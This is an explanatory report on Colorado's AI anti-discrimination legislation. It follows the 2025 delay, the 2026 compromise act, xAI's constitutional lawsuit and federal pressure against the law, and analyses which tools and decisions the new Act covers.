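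Rachel Beck of the Colorado Chamber Foundation told senators that developers and deployers each wanted to be responsible for the parts they controlled. Vendors do not make hiring decisions and often can't see their customers' data. Industry negotiators also warned that employers might outsource decisions to vendors to shift the blame. Rodriguez answered that an employer may not know what is inside the software it buys. He asked Adams Price, who chaired the Colorado Technology Association's board, whether a developer should be liable if a customer used its unmodified product as intended and someone was harmed. Price said someone should be liable, but not both companies.

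I would not call either position unreasonable, and neither removes the risk that someone pays for another's fault.

 Joint liability protects the applicant from a bankrupt employer at the vendor's expense, while separate liability leaves the loss with her.

The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that leading Democrats told colleagues on Sunday night they had the framework of a deal, but by Monday morning it was falling apart over liability. Rodriguez, the sponsor, said that business, consumer advocates, labor and educators had come together but that "big tech" would not accept the liability. Business was less united than his account suggests, since the Colorado Chamber had been among the groups warning against the liability clause. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said the proposed deal "fell short", according to the Alamosa Citizen's *Colorado special session leads to further delay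 of state's AI law*.

A delay passed because each camp preferred it to the other's bill. Industry could still hope for a lighter law, and Rodriguez avoided both a repeal and the longer postponement, to October 2026, that House Bill 1008's sponsors now wanted. The June 30 date also gave lawmakers a full regular session to try again. In a session called to close a deficit, a delay was also easier to pass because it cost nothing, while Joint Budget Committee Staff's *JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis* (2025) had put the rewritten bill's first-year cost at $4.8 million.

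The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* reports that the Senate passed the delay 32–2. The House followed on August 26. Titone took her name off the bill in protest. Simon saw the outcome as proof of the law's resilience, because 150 lobbyists had won only a few months' delay and no change in substance. Within nine months, the legislature voted to replace the law, with only seven members opposed.

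### What would compliance have cost?

Nobody has measured the cost of complying with the 2024 Act, because it never took effect. The figures that circulated were forecasts of widely varying quality.

A state presentation put the cost to the state's own agencies at $2.5 million to $5 million. Titone told Denver7 she was baffled, since nonpartisan staff had found in 2024 that the bill needed no appropriation. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004* (2025), an analysis by those same staff, explains the change. In 2024 they had assumed that the Act would not apply to existing state systems, most of which followed rules that people had programmed. Software suppliers then added generative AI to ordinary office products, and agencies had to work out which of these the Act covered. The courts' administrators believed the Act covered a system that gives people on probation a risk score,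 so they asked for seven full-time positions and got half of one.

The same analysis estimated that Rodriguez's August bill, as introduced, would cost at least $4.4 million in the first year and $7.1 million a year after that. For the probation system, for example, staff assumed that the bill would affect 71,000 people a year, that 10 percent would challenge the findings, and that each challenge would take 90 minutes, a workload of about six full-time jobs. These figures are for the replacement bill, not the 2024 Act, and they include the cost of the 20-characteristic list that Rodriguez later dropped.

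The much larger numbers came from the Common Sense Institute (2025), a business-friendly Colorado think tank whose online edition of the study names no funder. The institute fed several assumptions into a commercial model of the state economy. Its headline losses depend almost entirely on which assumption went in:

| What the institute assumed | Jobs forgone in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Growth in venture capital investment falls 17 percent | 328 |
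| Growth in venture capital investment falls 39.6 percent | 764 |
| Employers' spending on personnel technology rises 10 percent | 1,480 |
| The technology sector's contribution to economic growth falls about 40 percent | 30,359 |
| All production costs rise 1 percent in six industries | About 40,000 |

The 17 and 39.6 percent figures come from a study of investment in European technology firms after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect. Applying them to Colorado is already a stretch, because the GDPR governs nearly all use of personal data and the 2024 Act governed a short list of decisions. The institute called the 764-job result the "more likely scenario" of its two venture capital estimates. It then applied the same cut of roughly 40 percent to the growth of a sector that it says produces a fifth of the state's output. This made the estimated loss 40 times larger, with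 no evidence that a fall in the money raised per deal would reduce the whole sector's growth by the same proportion.

The 40,000 figure has an even weaker basis. The institute chose the 1 percent increase itself and described it as highly conservative. The increase applies to everything an industry spends, so a hospital group with annual costs of $500 million would have to spend another $5 million a year complying with the Act. The institute offers no compliance budget that comes close to that amount. It also mostly left out benefits to consumers. Its summary mistakenly lists $8.9 billion as lost personal income, while the body of the study gives that amount as lost business sales.

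The figures can show what would happen if costs rose by a given amount, but not whether the Act would have raised them that much, so the job losses shouldn't be treated as a forecast of its effects. Even so, The Colorado Sun's *Colorado's AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026), an opinion article that the Colorado Chamber reposted, still cited the 30,000 lost jobs and $5.5 billion in lost output after the repeal.

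Some of the smaller evidence is more believable. A director at the Boulder Chamber said he had spoken to businesses that were pausing expansions or considering a move out of state. Companies can hesitate over a law before it takes effect, so the worry was probably real. But we can't tell from what employers told a lobby group how many would have left, or how much of their hesitation came from this law. Moving also wouldn't have exempted a software vendor that kept selling to Colorado customers, because the Act applied to anyone doing business in the state.

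### Vague duties, small firms and the case for prevention

The complaint about vagueness has better support than the job figures. The Colorado Technology Association, a lobby group, told Polis in 2024 that "no one seems to have a good understanding" of how the requirements would work in practice. A year later, the legislature's nonpartisan staff found that state agencies disagreed about which of their systems the Act covered. Small companies had good reason to be unsure when government departments with lawyers could not agree.

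Logan Cerkovnik, who founded a Denver AI company, planned to offer general-purpose language models and feared he would be liable if a bank used one on loan applications without his encouragement. The Act partly addressed this concern by limiting a developer's duty of care to intended and contracted uses. He also asked whether the state was moving from punishing actual discrimination to policing the risk of it. The Act did make that change, which its supporters saw as its purpose.

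The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Polis to veto the bill, arguing that it could keep small businesses from using tools that help them compete with larger ones. The Act exempted many small deployers from its most expensive paperwork, but not small developers. Organizations of school boards and school executives also said they couldn't afford to comply by February 2026, and a school district can't raise prices to cover the cost.

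Consumer, labor and civil rights groups replied that people who are rejected rarely know enough to complain, so companies should have to act first. In August 2025 the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-004* (2025) recorded testimony supporting Rodriguez's disclosure bill from AARP, the state AFL-CIO, Consumer Reports and disability groups, among others. The ACLU of Colorado's *Coloradans Announce AI Sunshine Act to Protect Communities from Tech Discrimination* (2025) argued that people could not use existing laws against systems hidden from public scrutiny.

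These groups had never considered the 2024 Act especially strong. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told The Colorado Sun in 2024 that its enforcement was "very weak" and its small-business exemption too broad. He also said it originated in model legislation by a personnel software company. Workday, which makes personnel software, said it had not engaged with Colorado's lawmakers but welcomed the law. The industry was therefore never united against the law, and some of the law's defenders had less to lose from a rewrite than the heated debate in the Capitol suggested.

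The cost argument therefore seems to me weaker than it looked in the headlines, while the vagueness argument was sound.

 But vagueness is a reason to write clearer duties, and it does not by itself favor waiting for people to be harmed.

### The 2026 compromise

After the special session, Polis convened a working group on AI policy, which met for about six months and published a draft framework in March 2026. This moved the bargaining ahead of the legislature's final days, and most of it was over by the time Rodriguez introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on May 1, even later in the year than he had introduced his failed 2025 bill. According to a release from the Colorado House Democrats, the bill would enact many of the group's recommendations.

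Both sides also had more to fear if no new law passed. Companies would face the old law on June 30. Its supporters were defending a law that the attorney general temporarily could not enforce, after xAI's lawsuit and a federal executive order against state AI laws had added outside pressure.

The bill took two weeks from introduction to signature. The Colorado General Assembly lists the bill's prime sponsors as Rodriguez and Senate President James Coleman in the Senate, and Monica Duran and Jennifer Bacon in the House. Titone, who had sponsored both the 2024 Act and the August rewrite, is not among them.

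| Date in 2026 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| May 1 | Introduced in the Senate | |
| May 7 | Senate passes the bill | 34–1 |
| May 9 | House passes an amended version | 57–6 |
| May 12 | Senate accepts the House's changes | 34–1 |
| May 14 | Polis signs | |

The ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition, which had backed the August disclosure bill, also testified for this one at the May 5 hearing (Colorado General Assembly, 2026).

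Their side kept much of what a rejected person would notice: a warning that software is involved, an explanation after a bad outcome, a chance to correct wrong data and a right to ask for human review. It gave up the duty of care and the mandatory impact assessments, which were meant to catch discrimination before it hurt anyone. It also accepted that, until 2030, the attorney general must usually give companies 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

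Developers also got rid of the duty of care and defeated joint and several liability. In exchange, they accepted a rule for dividing fault between developers and deployers when someone sues under existing discrimination law. Beck had asked for something similar in August, when she wanted each company to answer for the part it controlled. According to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's analysis of the introduced bill, *SB 26-189* (2026), developers would not be liable for uses they had not intended, advertised or contracted for. Deployers no longer have to do annual assessments, but they still have to do most of the work of dealing with the people they turn down.

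The new law leaves the definition of discrimination to existing statutes, which met Polis's objection about intent, but it did not give him the national standard he had wanted. Legislative staff estimated that the law would cost the state about $121,000, for one year, mostly to pay a lawyer to help write the rules. This low figure overstates the saving because it includes only new spending. Staff assumed that agencies' existing budgets already covered the work of complying, and left any further requests for later budgets.

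## What did xAI and the federal government do to stop the law?

In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to work against state AI laws. Four months later, xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, and the Justice Department joined the lawsuit on xAI's side. The lawsuit led to an agreement to halt enforcement, which also covers the 2026 Act. No court has ruled on whether the 2024 Act was constitutional.

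### Trump's executive order

Colorado's is the only state law that Trump singled out in his order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that the law "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid affecting protected groups differently.

This argument has some merit. If a credit model correctly predicts that one group of applicants will default more often, a lender that adjusts the predictions to equalize approval rates makes them less accurate. But the Act covered only unlawful impact, and a lender can usually justify an accurate model. Some fixes also don't require false results, such as changing a résumé ranker so that it no longer drops people with employment gaps.

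An executive order can't repeal a state law. It instructs the president's own officials, so its force depends on the powers they already have.

| Who must act | What Trump told them to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws | 30 days |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 90 days |
| Commerce Department | Deny listed states some of the money left in a federal broadband program | 90 days |
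| All agencies | Consider denying discretionary grants to states that enforce such laws | None |
| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a national AI disclosure standard that overrides state ones | 90 days after the list, to begin |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state AI laws | 90 days |

The broadband penalty would apply only to "non-deployment" funds, not to money for building networks. The grant condition could have a broader effect, since a state with an AI law might have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving the money. Weiser said he would challenge the order if the administration withheld funds over the 2024 Act. The Commerce Department's list was due in March 2026, but the department had still not published it when the law firm Jenner & Block sent clients *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging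 Colorado AI Act* (2026) in May.

The FTC's task rests on an unusual theory. If a state made a lender's model report a 4 percent risk of default when the data pointed to 6 percent, the output would be deceptive. Federal law forbids deceptive business practices, and it prevails over state law. The theory is weak at its first step because Colorado never told anyone to misreport a risk. A policy statement also doesn't bind courts. The commission has still kept up the pressure. After the repeal, the law firm Arnold & Porter reported that the FTC did not consider Colorado's narrowing of its law sufficient.

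### xAI's claim that Colorado was regulating speech

xAI is based in California and has no offices in Colorado. In xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on April 9, the company says the Act would have covered it because customers use its language model, Grok, to help make consequential decisions. It made six constitutional claims and asked the court to stop Weiser from enforcing the Act against it.

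The case was on hold by June 12, when Weiser's answer was due, and he never filed one. The state's arguments are therefore not on record, though it could have replied in several ways.

xAI's longest claim is that the duty of reasonable care violated the First Amendment. The reasoning runs like this:

1. Engineers who train and tune Grok are expressing a view about how an AI should behave. The Supreme Court has treated designing video games and curating social media feeds as expression, and xAI says this is no different.
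2. To guard against discrimination, xAI would have to change the training data, the tuning or the model itself, and so change its message. Users would also lose their right to receive Grok's unaltered answers.
3. The Act imposed this burden only for certain subjects, such as hiring and lending, and exempted tools meant to increase diversity. It therefore favored some content and one viewpoint.
4. A law like that survives only if it is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest, and Colorado could have relied on its existing discrimination laws.

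The best reply is that the Act regulated decisions and that any effect on speech was incidental. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court explained that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign and still not be a regulation of speech. A score that decides who gets an interview looks more like part of the hiring process than like speech.

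That reply is stronger against a company selling résumé rankers than against xAI. Grok also answers questions about history and politics, and retraining it to treat job applicants fairly might change those answers too. Still, xAI had some control over its exposure, because the duty of care covered only a system's intended and contracted uses. Its consumer terms already forbid using Grok for high-stakes automated decisions about matters such as jobs, credit and housing, but its business terms don't expressly forbid this. Adding a ban to the business terms would have narrowed the duty considerably, though xAI would also have lost customers.

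xAI separately claims that the law violates its freedom of speech by requiring it to tell customers, the public and the attorney general how it deals with algorithmic discrimination. Freedom of speech includes a right to stay silent, even about facts, but courts are more lenient when a state makes a business disclose information that is "purely factual" and "uncontroversial". That rule comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements. xAI argues that the rule doesn't apply here because the disclosures are not advertising and researchers disagree about how to measure or remove bias. It adds that Colorado could test the models itself and publish the results.

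Colorado could have answered that an employer can't judge a ranker without information from its maker, and that outside testing won't reveal what went into the training data. It could also have pointed to California, where xAI is fighting a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to suspend that law in March, faulting the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". By July the dispute had reached the Ninth Circuit appeals court, where the Knight Institute, a free-speech organization, sided with California. Its brief, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), defends transparency laws as a way to break large companies' monopoly on information about their systems.

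Neither the ruling nor the brief binds a court in Colorado, and the two laws differ. The other law calls for a summary of training data, which is mostly factual, while Colorado's called for a developer's assessment of the risk that its product would discriminate, which takes judgment. xAI also cites *NetChoice v. Weiser*, a 2025 decision of the federal court in Colorado, as applying the strictest test to compelled statements about a product's risks. This was probably the harder of the two speech claims for the state to answer.

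### Reach beyond Colorado, and vagueness

Under the Constitution's Commerce Clause, one state may not directly regulate business that takes place wholly in another. The 2024 Act protected Colorado residents wherever they were. xAI gives the example of a Coloradan visiting an out-of-state clinic that uses Grok under a contract signed elsewhere. If Grok contributed to a medical decision, Colorado law could apply to a company in California because of something that happened in a state such as Arizona.

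The clinic case is a good example, but it doesn't support xAI's whole claim. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to strike down a California law on pork merely because it affected farms in other states. The Court left open whether a state may directly regulate out-of-state dealings by people with no connection to it. xAI does have a connection to Colorado, since by its own account it has business customers and many registered users there. A court could have excluded the clinic case and left the rest of the Act intact. xAI also complains that it would be liable even for unforeseeable harm, which is hard to reconcile with a duty limited to known or "reasonably foreseeable" risks.

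A related claim relies on the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. xAI counts the cost of changing Grok for the whole country as a burden, but gives no figure. It calls the benefits speculative because the legislature included no findings in the Act that AI systems discriminate. Colorado could reply that preventing unlawful discrimination is a benefit even without such findings. xAI's argument is also a little inconsistent, because it says here that existing laws "already prohibit discriminatory outcomes", but its speech claim faults the Act for going beyond intentional discrimination.

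The vagueness claim rests on the Due Process Clause, which requires a law to give fair notice of what it forbids, especially where speech is involved. xAI asks how far back "historical discrimination" goes, whether it includes the 19th-century treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants, and how many complaints make a "credible report". It also objects that one official would both write the rules and enforce them.

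Courts have applied "reasonable care" in negligence cases for generations without a statutory definition, and rules could have settled the question about credible reports. "Substantial factor" was a more serious problem. xAI describes a judge who asks an AI system for a spreadsheet of clerkship applicants' names, schools and grades, and argues that the spreadsheet would be "content" used as a basis for hiring. The Act's exclusion for narrow procedural tasks probably covers that case, but a summary of each applicant's writing sample would be harder to classify. The disagreement among Colorado agencies over the Act's scope would not have helped Weiser in court.

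### Equal protection and the Justice Department

xAI's last claim concerns the exception for tools used to widen a pool of applicants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The company argues that the Act gave it a choice. It could leave Grok alone, pay for compliance and risk penalties, or it could build a model that favored particular groups and escape the duty of care. Rewarding developers for race-conscious treatment amounts to classifying people by race, xAI says, and the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause allows this only for a compelling reason, which the legislature never gave.

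The choice was less real than xAI suggests. The exception applied only to a system offered or used for the "sole purpose" of widening a pool, so a model that also drafts emails and analyzes business data would not qualify. Nor did the exception protect anyone from other laws, so an employer that rejected applicants because they were white would still have violated federal employment law. But the words "redress historical discrimination" strengthened xAI's argument, because the Supreme Court has held that remedying discrimination by society in general does not justify racial preferences. A court might have struck out the exception and kept the duty.

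On April 24, the Justice Department (2026) announced that it was moving to join the case on xAI's side. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) calls this the administration's first step in court to limit state regulation of AI. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the federal government join an equal protection case if the US Attorney General certifies that the case is of general public importance. Weiser didn't oppose the motion, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted it the same day without ruling on the government's arguments against the law.

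The department also attacked the diversity exception, but its broader argument did not depend on it. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, which reproduces the docket, quotes the central passage. The Act required deployers to watch for differences in results between groups. The department argued that such differences are inevitable, so deployers afraid of liability would adjust their systems until the differences disappeared, and "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". On this view, the Act would push companies to discriminate intentionally to avoid liability for unintentional discrimination.

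Colorado had a decent answer, because unequal results alone did not violate the Act and companies can often reduce a disparity without looking at anyone's race or sex. For example, dropping the gap rule from the résumé ranker would help both men and women with long gaps.

The department's worry has some basis, because adjusting scores by group may be cheaper than proving that each criterion is necessary for the job. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that threw out the results of a promotion exam because too few Black candidates had passed. The city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. In 2015, the Court upheld disparate-impact claims in housing but warned against using them to impose quotas. Federal law thus allows disparate-impact claims while limiting race-based steps to avoid them, which creates some tension. If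 the department's argument succeeded in full, it would be hard to confine to Colorado, because federal employment law also recognizes disparate impact.

### What the court ordered on April 27

NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado’s New AI Law* (2026) made the next step sound like a defeat for the state. StateScoop's *Colorado attorney general to delay enforcing AI law after xAI lawsuit* (2026) more accurately presented it as Weiser's choice.

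Chung (2026), in *Minute Order*, granted a joint motion from all three parties. Its title included a "Stipulation to Temporarily Stay Enforcement", which is an agreement between opposing parties to pause enforcement temporarily. The court's order makes Weiser's promise to pause enforcement legally binding.

Chung gave practical reasons for the order, such as sparing the parties the cost of litigation. The order was not a restraining order. To win one over the state's objection, xAI would have had to show that it was likely to succeed, and Chung made no finding on that. He is also a magistrate judge, and under federal law a magistrate judge can't decide a contested request for an injunction unless all the parties consent to his handling the case, which the docket shows they had not done.

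Weiser agreed not to investigate or bring enforcement actions over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. He did not concede that the Act was unconstitutional. xAI quotes him calling it "really problematic" the previous August, but a law can be bad policy and still be constitutional.

The agreement gave companies more than the lawsuit had sought. xAI had asked for protection only for itself, but the order bars enforcement against anyone. Because the cut-off depends on when a violation happened, the order, read literally, also means that the attorney general can never pursue a violation from the protected period, even after the pause ends.

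### Where the case stands

The compromise that lawmakers reached in May removed most of what xAI was challenging. A claim becomes moot when a court can no longer give the plaintiff any useful relief. Based on a reading of the two laws, the speech claim against the duty of care and the equal protection claim look moot, because the 2026 Act has no duty of care and leaves the definition of discrimination to existing statutes. The other claims could return as challenges to the 2026 Act's own disclosures, definitions or reach outside Colorado. No judge has declared any of the six claims moot.

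xAI had not amended its complaint to challenge the 2026 Act by November 16, when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse last updated its copy of the docket. Nor had it requested the preliminary injunction. The only entries since April concern a lawyer who withdrew from the case in October.

xAI may not have given up, despite its silence, because its deadline depends on the attorney general's rules. The order gives the company 28 days after "final adoption" of rules under the 2024 Act or its replacement. Bloomberg Government reported that new legislation could also start the 28-day period, but the order mentions only rulemaking. The rules were still in draft when the attorney general's office held a hearing on October 26, and Crenshaw complained that the final version would arrive only shortly before the law took effect.

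The 2026 Act is therefore likely to take effect while the attorney general can't enforce it. If the attorney general adopted final rules on December 18, for instance, xAI would have until January 15 to request an injunction. If the court then ruled on April 1, the attorney general could act only on violations that occurred after April 15. Weiser leaves office in January, but xAI sued him in his official capacity, so his successor inherits the case and the promise.

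### Could Congress override the law?

Congress could end the argument by passing a law that expressly overrides state rules on automated decisions, but as of early December 2026 it has not.

In 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI, including laws on "automated decision systems". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

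Trump's December order told two of his advisers to draft a new legislative proposal. The proposal could not override otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most rules on data centers, or rules on a state's own use of AI. The order did not list discrimination in hiring, housing and lending among these exceptions, although it allowed more topics to be added. The White House published a legislative framework on March 20, 2026, and xAI quotes its warning that the framework could succeed "only if it is applied uniformly across the United States".

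The framework has no legal force unless Congress enacts it, and its effect on Colorado would depend on the wording. A federal law that covered only companies that build AI models might leave an employer's duties to rejected applicants in place. A law worded like the 2025 House bill would probably suspend most of the 2026 Act, regardless of how xAI's lawsuit ended.

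## Which tools and decisions does the 2026 Act cover?

Companies have until January 1 to work out whether the 2026 Act covers their software. To be covered, software must be automated decision-making technology (ADMT), be used in a "consequential decision" about a "consumer", and "materially influence" that decision. Most disputes will probably be about material influence, for which the attorney general proposed two competing tests.

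### Tools, decisions and people

The 2026 Act defines ADMT broadly, as any technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or ranking, that people use to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The technology doesn't have to be AI, so a landlord's twenty-year-old points formula could qualify. The 2024 Act covered only systems that infer how to generate their outputs.

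ADMT carries no duties by itself. The duties, such as notices and explanations, apply only to covered ADMT, meaning ADMT that someone uses to materially influence a consequential decision. The decision has to concern one of seven "covered domains":

- education enrollment or an education opportunity
- a job, or an opportunity that may lead to one, as an employee
- the lease or purchase of a home in Colorado
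- financial or lending services
- insurance, including pricing and claims
- health care
- essential government services and public benefits

The 2026 Act's list omits legal services, which were on the 2024 Act's list. The employment item requires an actual or possible employer-employee relationship, so it seems to exclude a delivery app that uses software to choose among genuinely independent drivers.

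Within these domains, a decision is consequential if it relates to a person's access, eligibility, selection or compensation. A decision about price or other terms counts if it is reasonably likely to "materially limit, delay, effectively deny, or otherwise fundamentally alter" access. If screening software recommends a deposit of three months' rent and the applicant can't raise the money, the deposit effectively denies access to the home. A lender that adds a quarter of a percentage point to a car loan probably hasn't limited anyone's access to the loan. The Act sets no numerical threshold between the two. Pay is easier to classify because the definition also lists "compensation" without an access condition, so software that sets an employee's salary should count even if the employee takes the job.

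The 2024 Act protected only Colorado residents. The 2026 Act's definition of "consumer" also includes any individual whose access to an opportunity in Colorado is being decided by a company doing business there, so it protects a Wyoming family applying for an apartment in Denver. It is less clear whether the Act protects a Wyoming resident applying for a job in Denver. The definition mentions "a job applicant who is a Colorado resident", which suggests that the legislature meant to exclude other applicants, but the broader phrase that follows seems to include them.

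Interest groups already disagree about which decisions the rules should cover. In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), the privacy group EPIC, the consumer federation CFA and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked the attorney general to name more examples of consequential decisions, including placement in gifted programs, the ranking of staff for layoffs and the assignment of a particular apartment within a building. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, Crenshaw (2026) asked that the rules exclude credit underwriting and routine risk-based pricing that federal law already regulates. He also complained that the August draft's definition of a financial service might cover installment plans for phones. The attorney general could hardly exclude underwriting altogether, since the legislature named lending as a covered domain and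 wrote special notice provisions for lenders.

### What the Act leaves out

The definitions of ADMT and of a consequential decision each contain exclusions. A use that falls under an exclusion in either definition is outside the Act.

| Excluded | Condition |
|---|---|
| Calculators, databases, data storage, spell-checkers, firewalls, antivirus and anti-malware tools, spam and robocall filters, networking and basic web services | None |
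| Spreadsheets | They require human analysis and use no machine learning or language model |
| Tools that summarize, organize or present information for human review | They produce no score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision |
| Chatbots and similar conversational tools | Nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions, and a use policy forbids it |
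| Scheduling, customer-service triage, classroom personalization and other routine processes | They do not materially influence a consequential decision |
| Narrow procedural tasks | They neither generate an inference about a person nor materially influence the decision |
| Advertising, marketing, product recommendations, search and content moderation | None |
| Cybersecurity, fraud prevention and controls against money laundering | None that applies to all of them |
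| Compliance with economic sanctions | No facial recognition, except solely to confirm identity |

The 2024 Act excluded a list of everyday technologies unless they were used for a consequential decision, but the 2026 Act's list of exclusions has no such exception. A product that ranks the people in a database would be doing more than a database does, even if its vendor calls it one.

Some tools that the Act excludes unconditionally could still affect who gets a job or a loan. If an employer uses software that shows a job advertisement mainly to men, the women who never see it have no rights under the Act, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. The Act also appears to exclude an identity check that wrongly flags a loan applicant as a fraud risk, even if the lender rejects her because of it.

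The chatbot exclusion depends partly on how customers use the chatbot. A recruiter who asks a general-purpose chatbot to score ten candidates intends to use it in a consequential decision, so the exclusion no longer applies. EPIC and its allies want the rules to say so, while Crenshaw wants them to protect a developer whose customer chose that use on its own. The rules could do both, because the recruiter's employer could owe duties that the developer does not.

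### Which organizations get special treatment

The 2026 Act applies to organizations of any size, as Zweifel-Keegan notes, including nonprofits. A bakery with six employees that relies on a job site's applicant scores could therefore be a deployer. Crenshaw warns that small businesses may abandon such tools or leave the Colorado market. But the 2024 Act's exemption for small deployers mainly spared them impact assessments and risk programs, which the 2026 Act doesn't require of anyone.

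Several industries do get their own arrangements:

- An insurer subject to Colorado's existing law on insurers' algorithms automatically complies in its insurance business, but not when it hires people.
- Most of the Act does not apply to health providers and plans covered by HIPAA, or to contractors serving them, except in employment decisions. A provider has to operate from a location in Colorado to qualify. Providers and plans must still give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, and must explain any use of covered ADMT to decide who gets financial assistance.
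- Most of the Act also does not apply to medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration oversees, or to drug and device research under its oversight.
- Lenders and schools remain covered but can meet some duties through notices and procedures that federal law already requires of them.

The health exemption removes most hospitals and health plans from a domain they would otherwise dominate. Banks, by contrast, lost the conditional exemption they had under the 2024 Act.

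Developers are companies that make or sell covered ADMT, build components meant for it, or modify another tool so that it becomes covered. A company that builds a tool only for itself is not a developer, though it can be a deployer. The definition also excludes component makers that didn't know their component had gone into covered ADMT, and the original maker of a product that an unrelated company has since converted to a different use.

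The Act doesn't define "deploy". If a staffing agency runs the software and sends an employer a shortlist, the deployer might be the agency, the employer, or both. In the *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) that accompanied the August draft, the Colorado Department of Law acknowledged that the Act did not explicitly address this arrangement and asked the public who should be responsible.

### Two tests for a factor too small to count

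An output materially influences a decision if it meets two conditions. Someone must use it as a "non-de minimis factor" in making the decision, meaning a factor large enough to matter. It must also affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying", or otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

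The second part is worded awkwardly because it begins with the outcome and ends with how people reach it, and a tool can affect how people decide without affecting the outcome. For example, a score can change the order in which a recruiter reads 400 résumés without changing who gets the job. Perhaps because of such problems, the legislature let the attorney general clarify "materially influence" with presumptions, examples and objective indicators. In August his office offered the public two versions.

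Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its impact on the outcome is "trifling, trivial, or incidental". An output can still count when other factors mattered more. The department would consider whether the decision-maker saw the output before deciding, whether the decision matched it, whether the decision-maker looked at the primary evidence, and how independent their judgment was.

Under Standard 2, a factor is de minimis if it is not a "substantial factor", which may be the case when independent information played a "significantly larger role". This test gives more weight to the human's part in the decision. It depends on whether that person analyzed other information, how much the output mattered by comparison, and whether the other information supported the outcome. It also depends on whether the person understood the subject and had authority to make or change the decision.

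For example, an employer might score each of three finalists for a job on a 100-point scale, with up to 60 points for an interview, 25 for references and 15 from résumé-ranking software.

| Finalist | Interview | References | Software | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beth | 50 | 18 | 10 | 78 |
| Ana | 52 | 18 | 5 | 75 |
| Cara | 40 | 10 | 4 | 54 |

Beth gets the job. Cara would have lost even without the software, because the other evidence put her far behind. The software's share of the points is still more than trivial, so it probably counts against her under Standard 1. It probably doesn't under Standard 2, because the interview and references played a much larger role.

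Ana would have beaten Beth by 70 points to 68 if the employer had ignored the software. Under Standard 2, the employer could argue that the software supplied only 15 of the 100 points. But the other information favored Ana, so it was not consistent with her rejection, and that should weigh heavily in her favor. Standard 2 need not excuse a small factor that decides a close contest, although a careless reading of "significantly larger role" would excuse it.

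Under Standard 2, the tool may have materially influenced Ana's rejection but not Cara's, even though the employer used it in the same way for everyone. The employer has to notify people before it uses covered ADMT, when it can't know which of them the output will affect, so a cautious employer would notify everyone.

Standard 1 is closer to the ordinary meaning of the statute. Standard 2 treats any factor that is less than substantial as de minimis, even if it is more than trifling. A consumer group could argue that this rewrites the definition instead of clarifying it. Industry's best answer is that the statute separately requires an effect on the outcome, so the legislature wanted more than the mere presence of a score. Companies attacked the phrase "substantial factor" in the 2024 Act, but industry supports it in Standard 2, where it is the narrower option.

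### The presumption of material influence

Neither the attorney general nor a rejected applicant can see inside a recruiter's head. Both standards therefore presume material influence when an output ranks, scores or classifies a person, makes some other inference about them, sets a threshold, or narrows the options, and three conditions hold:

1. The output pertains to the person the decision is about.
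2. The decision-maker reviewed it before or during the decision, or someone used it to screen what the decision-maker would see.
3. It is consistent with the outcome.

A low score followed by a rejection is the obvious case. The company can then try to rebut the presumption, and different evidence would help under each of the two standards.

Under Standard 1, the company might show that the decision-maker recorded a judgment before the score was available, never looked at the score, or made a decision that contradicted it. It might also show that a documented and consistently applied rule, such as a minimum grade point average, determined the outcome, or offer other persuasive evidence of independence. Under Standard 2, the company would show that a person with enough authority and understanding independently reviewed substantial other information, and that this information supported the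 outcome. Standard 2 joins its four elements with "and", so a company should probably expect to prove all of them.

Lenders objected that this suits people better than it suits automated systems. AFSA (2026), a trade group for consumer lenders, preferred Standard 2 but pointed out that lenders often decide loan applications by a fixed policy, such as refusing anyone with a recent bankruptcy, rather than by case-by-case human analysis. Its example of a minimum credit score is less convincing, because a credit score is itself a computed output about a person, so a cut-off based on one is not obviously independent of ADMT.

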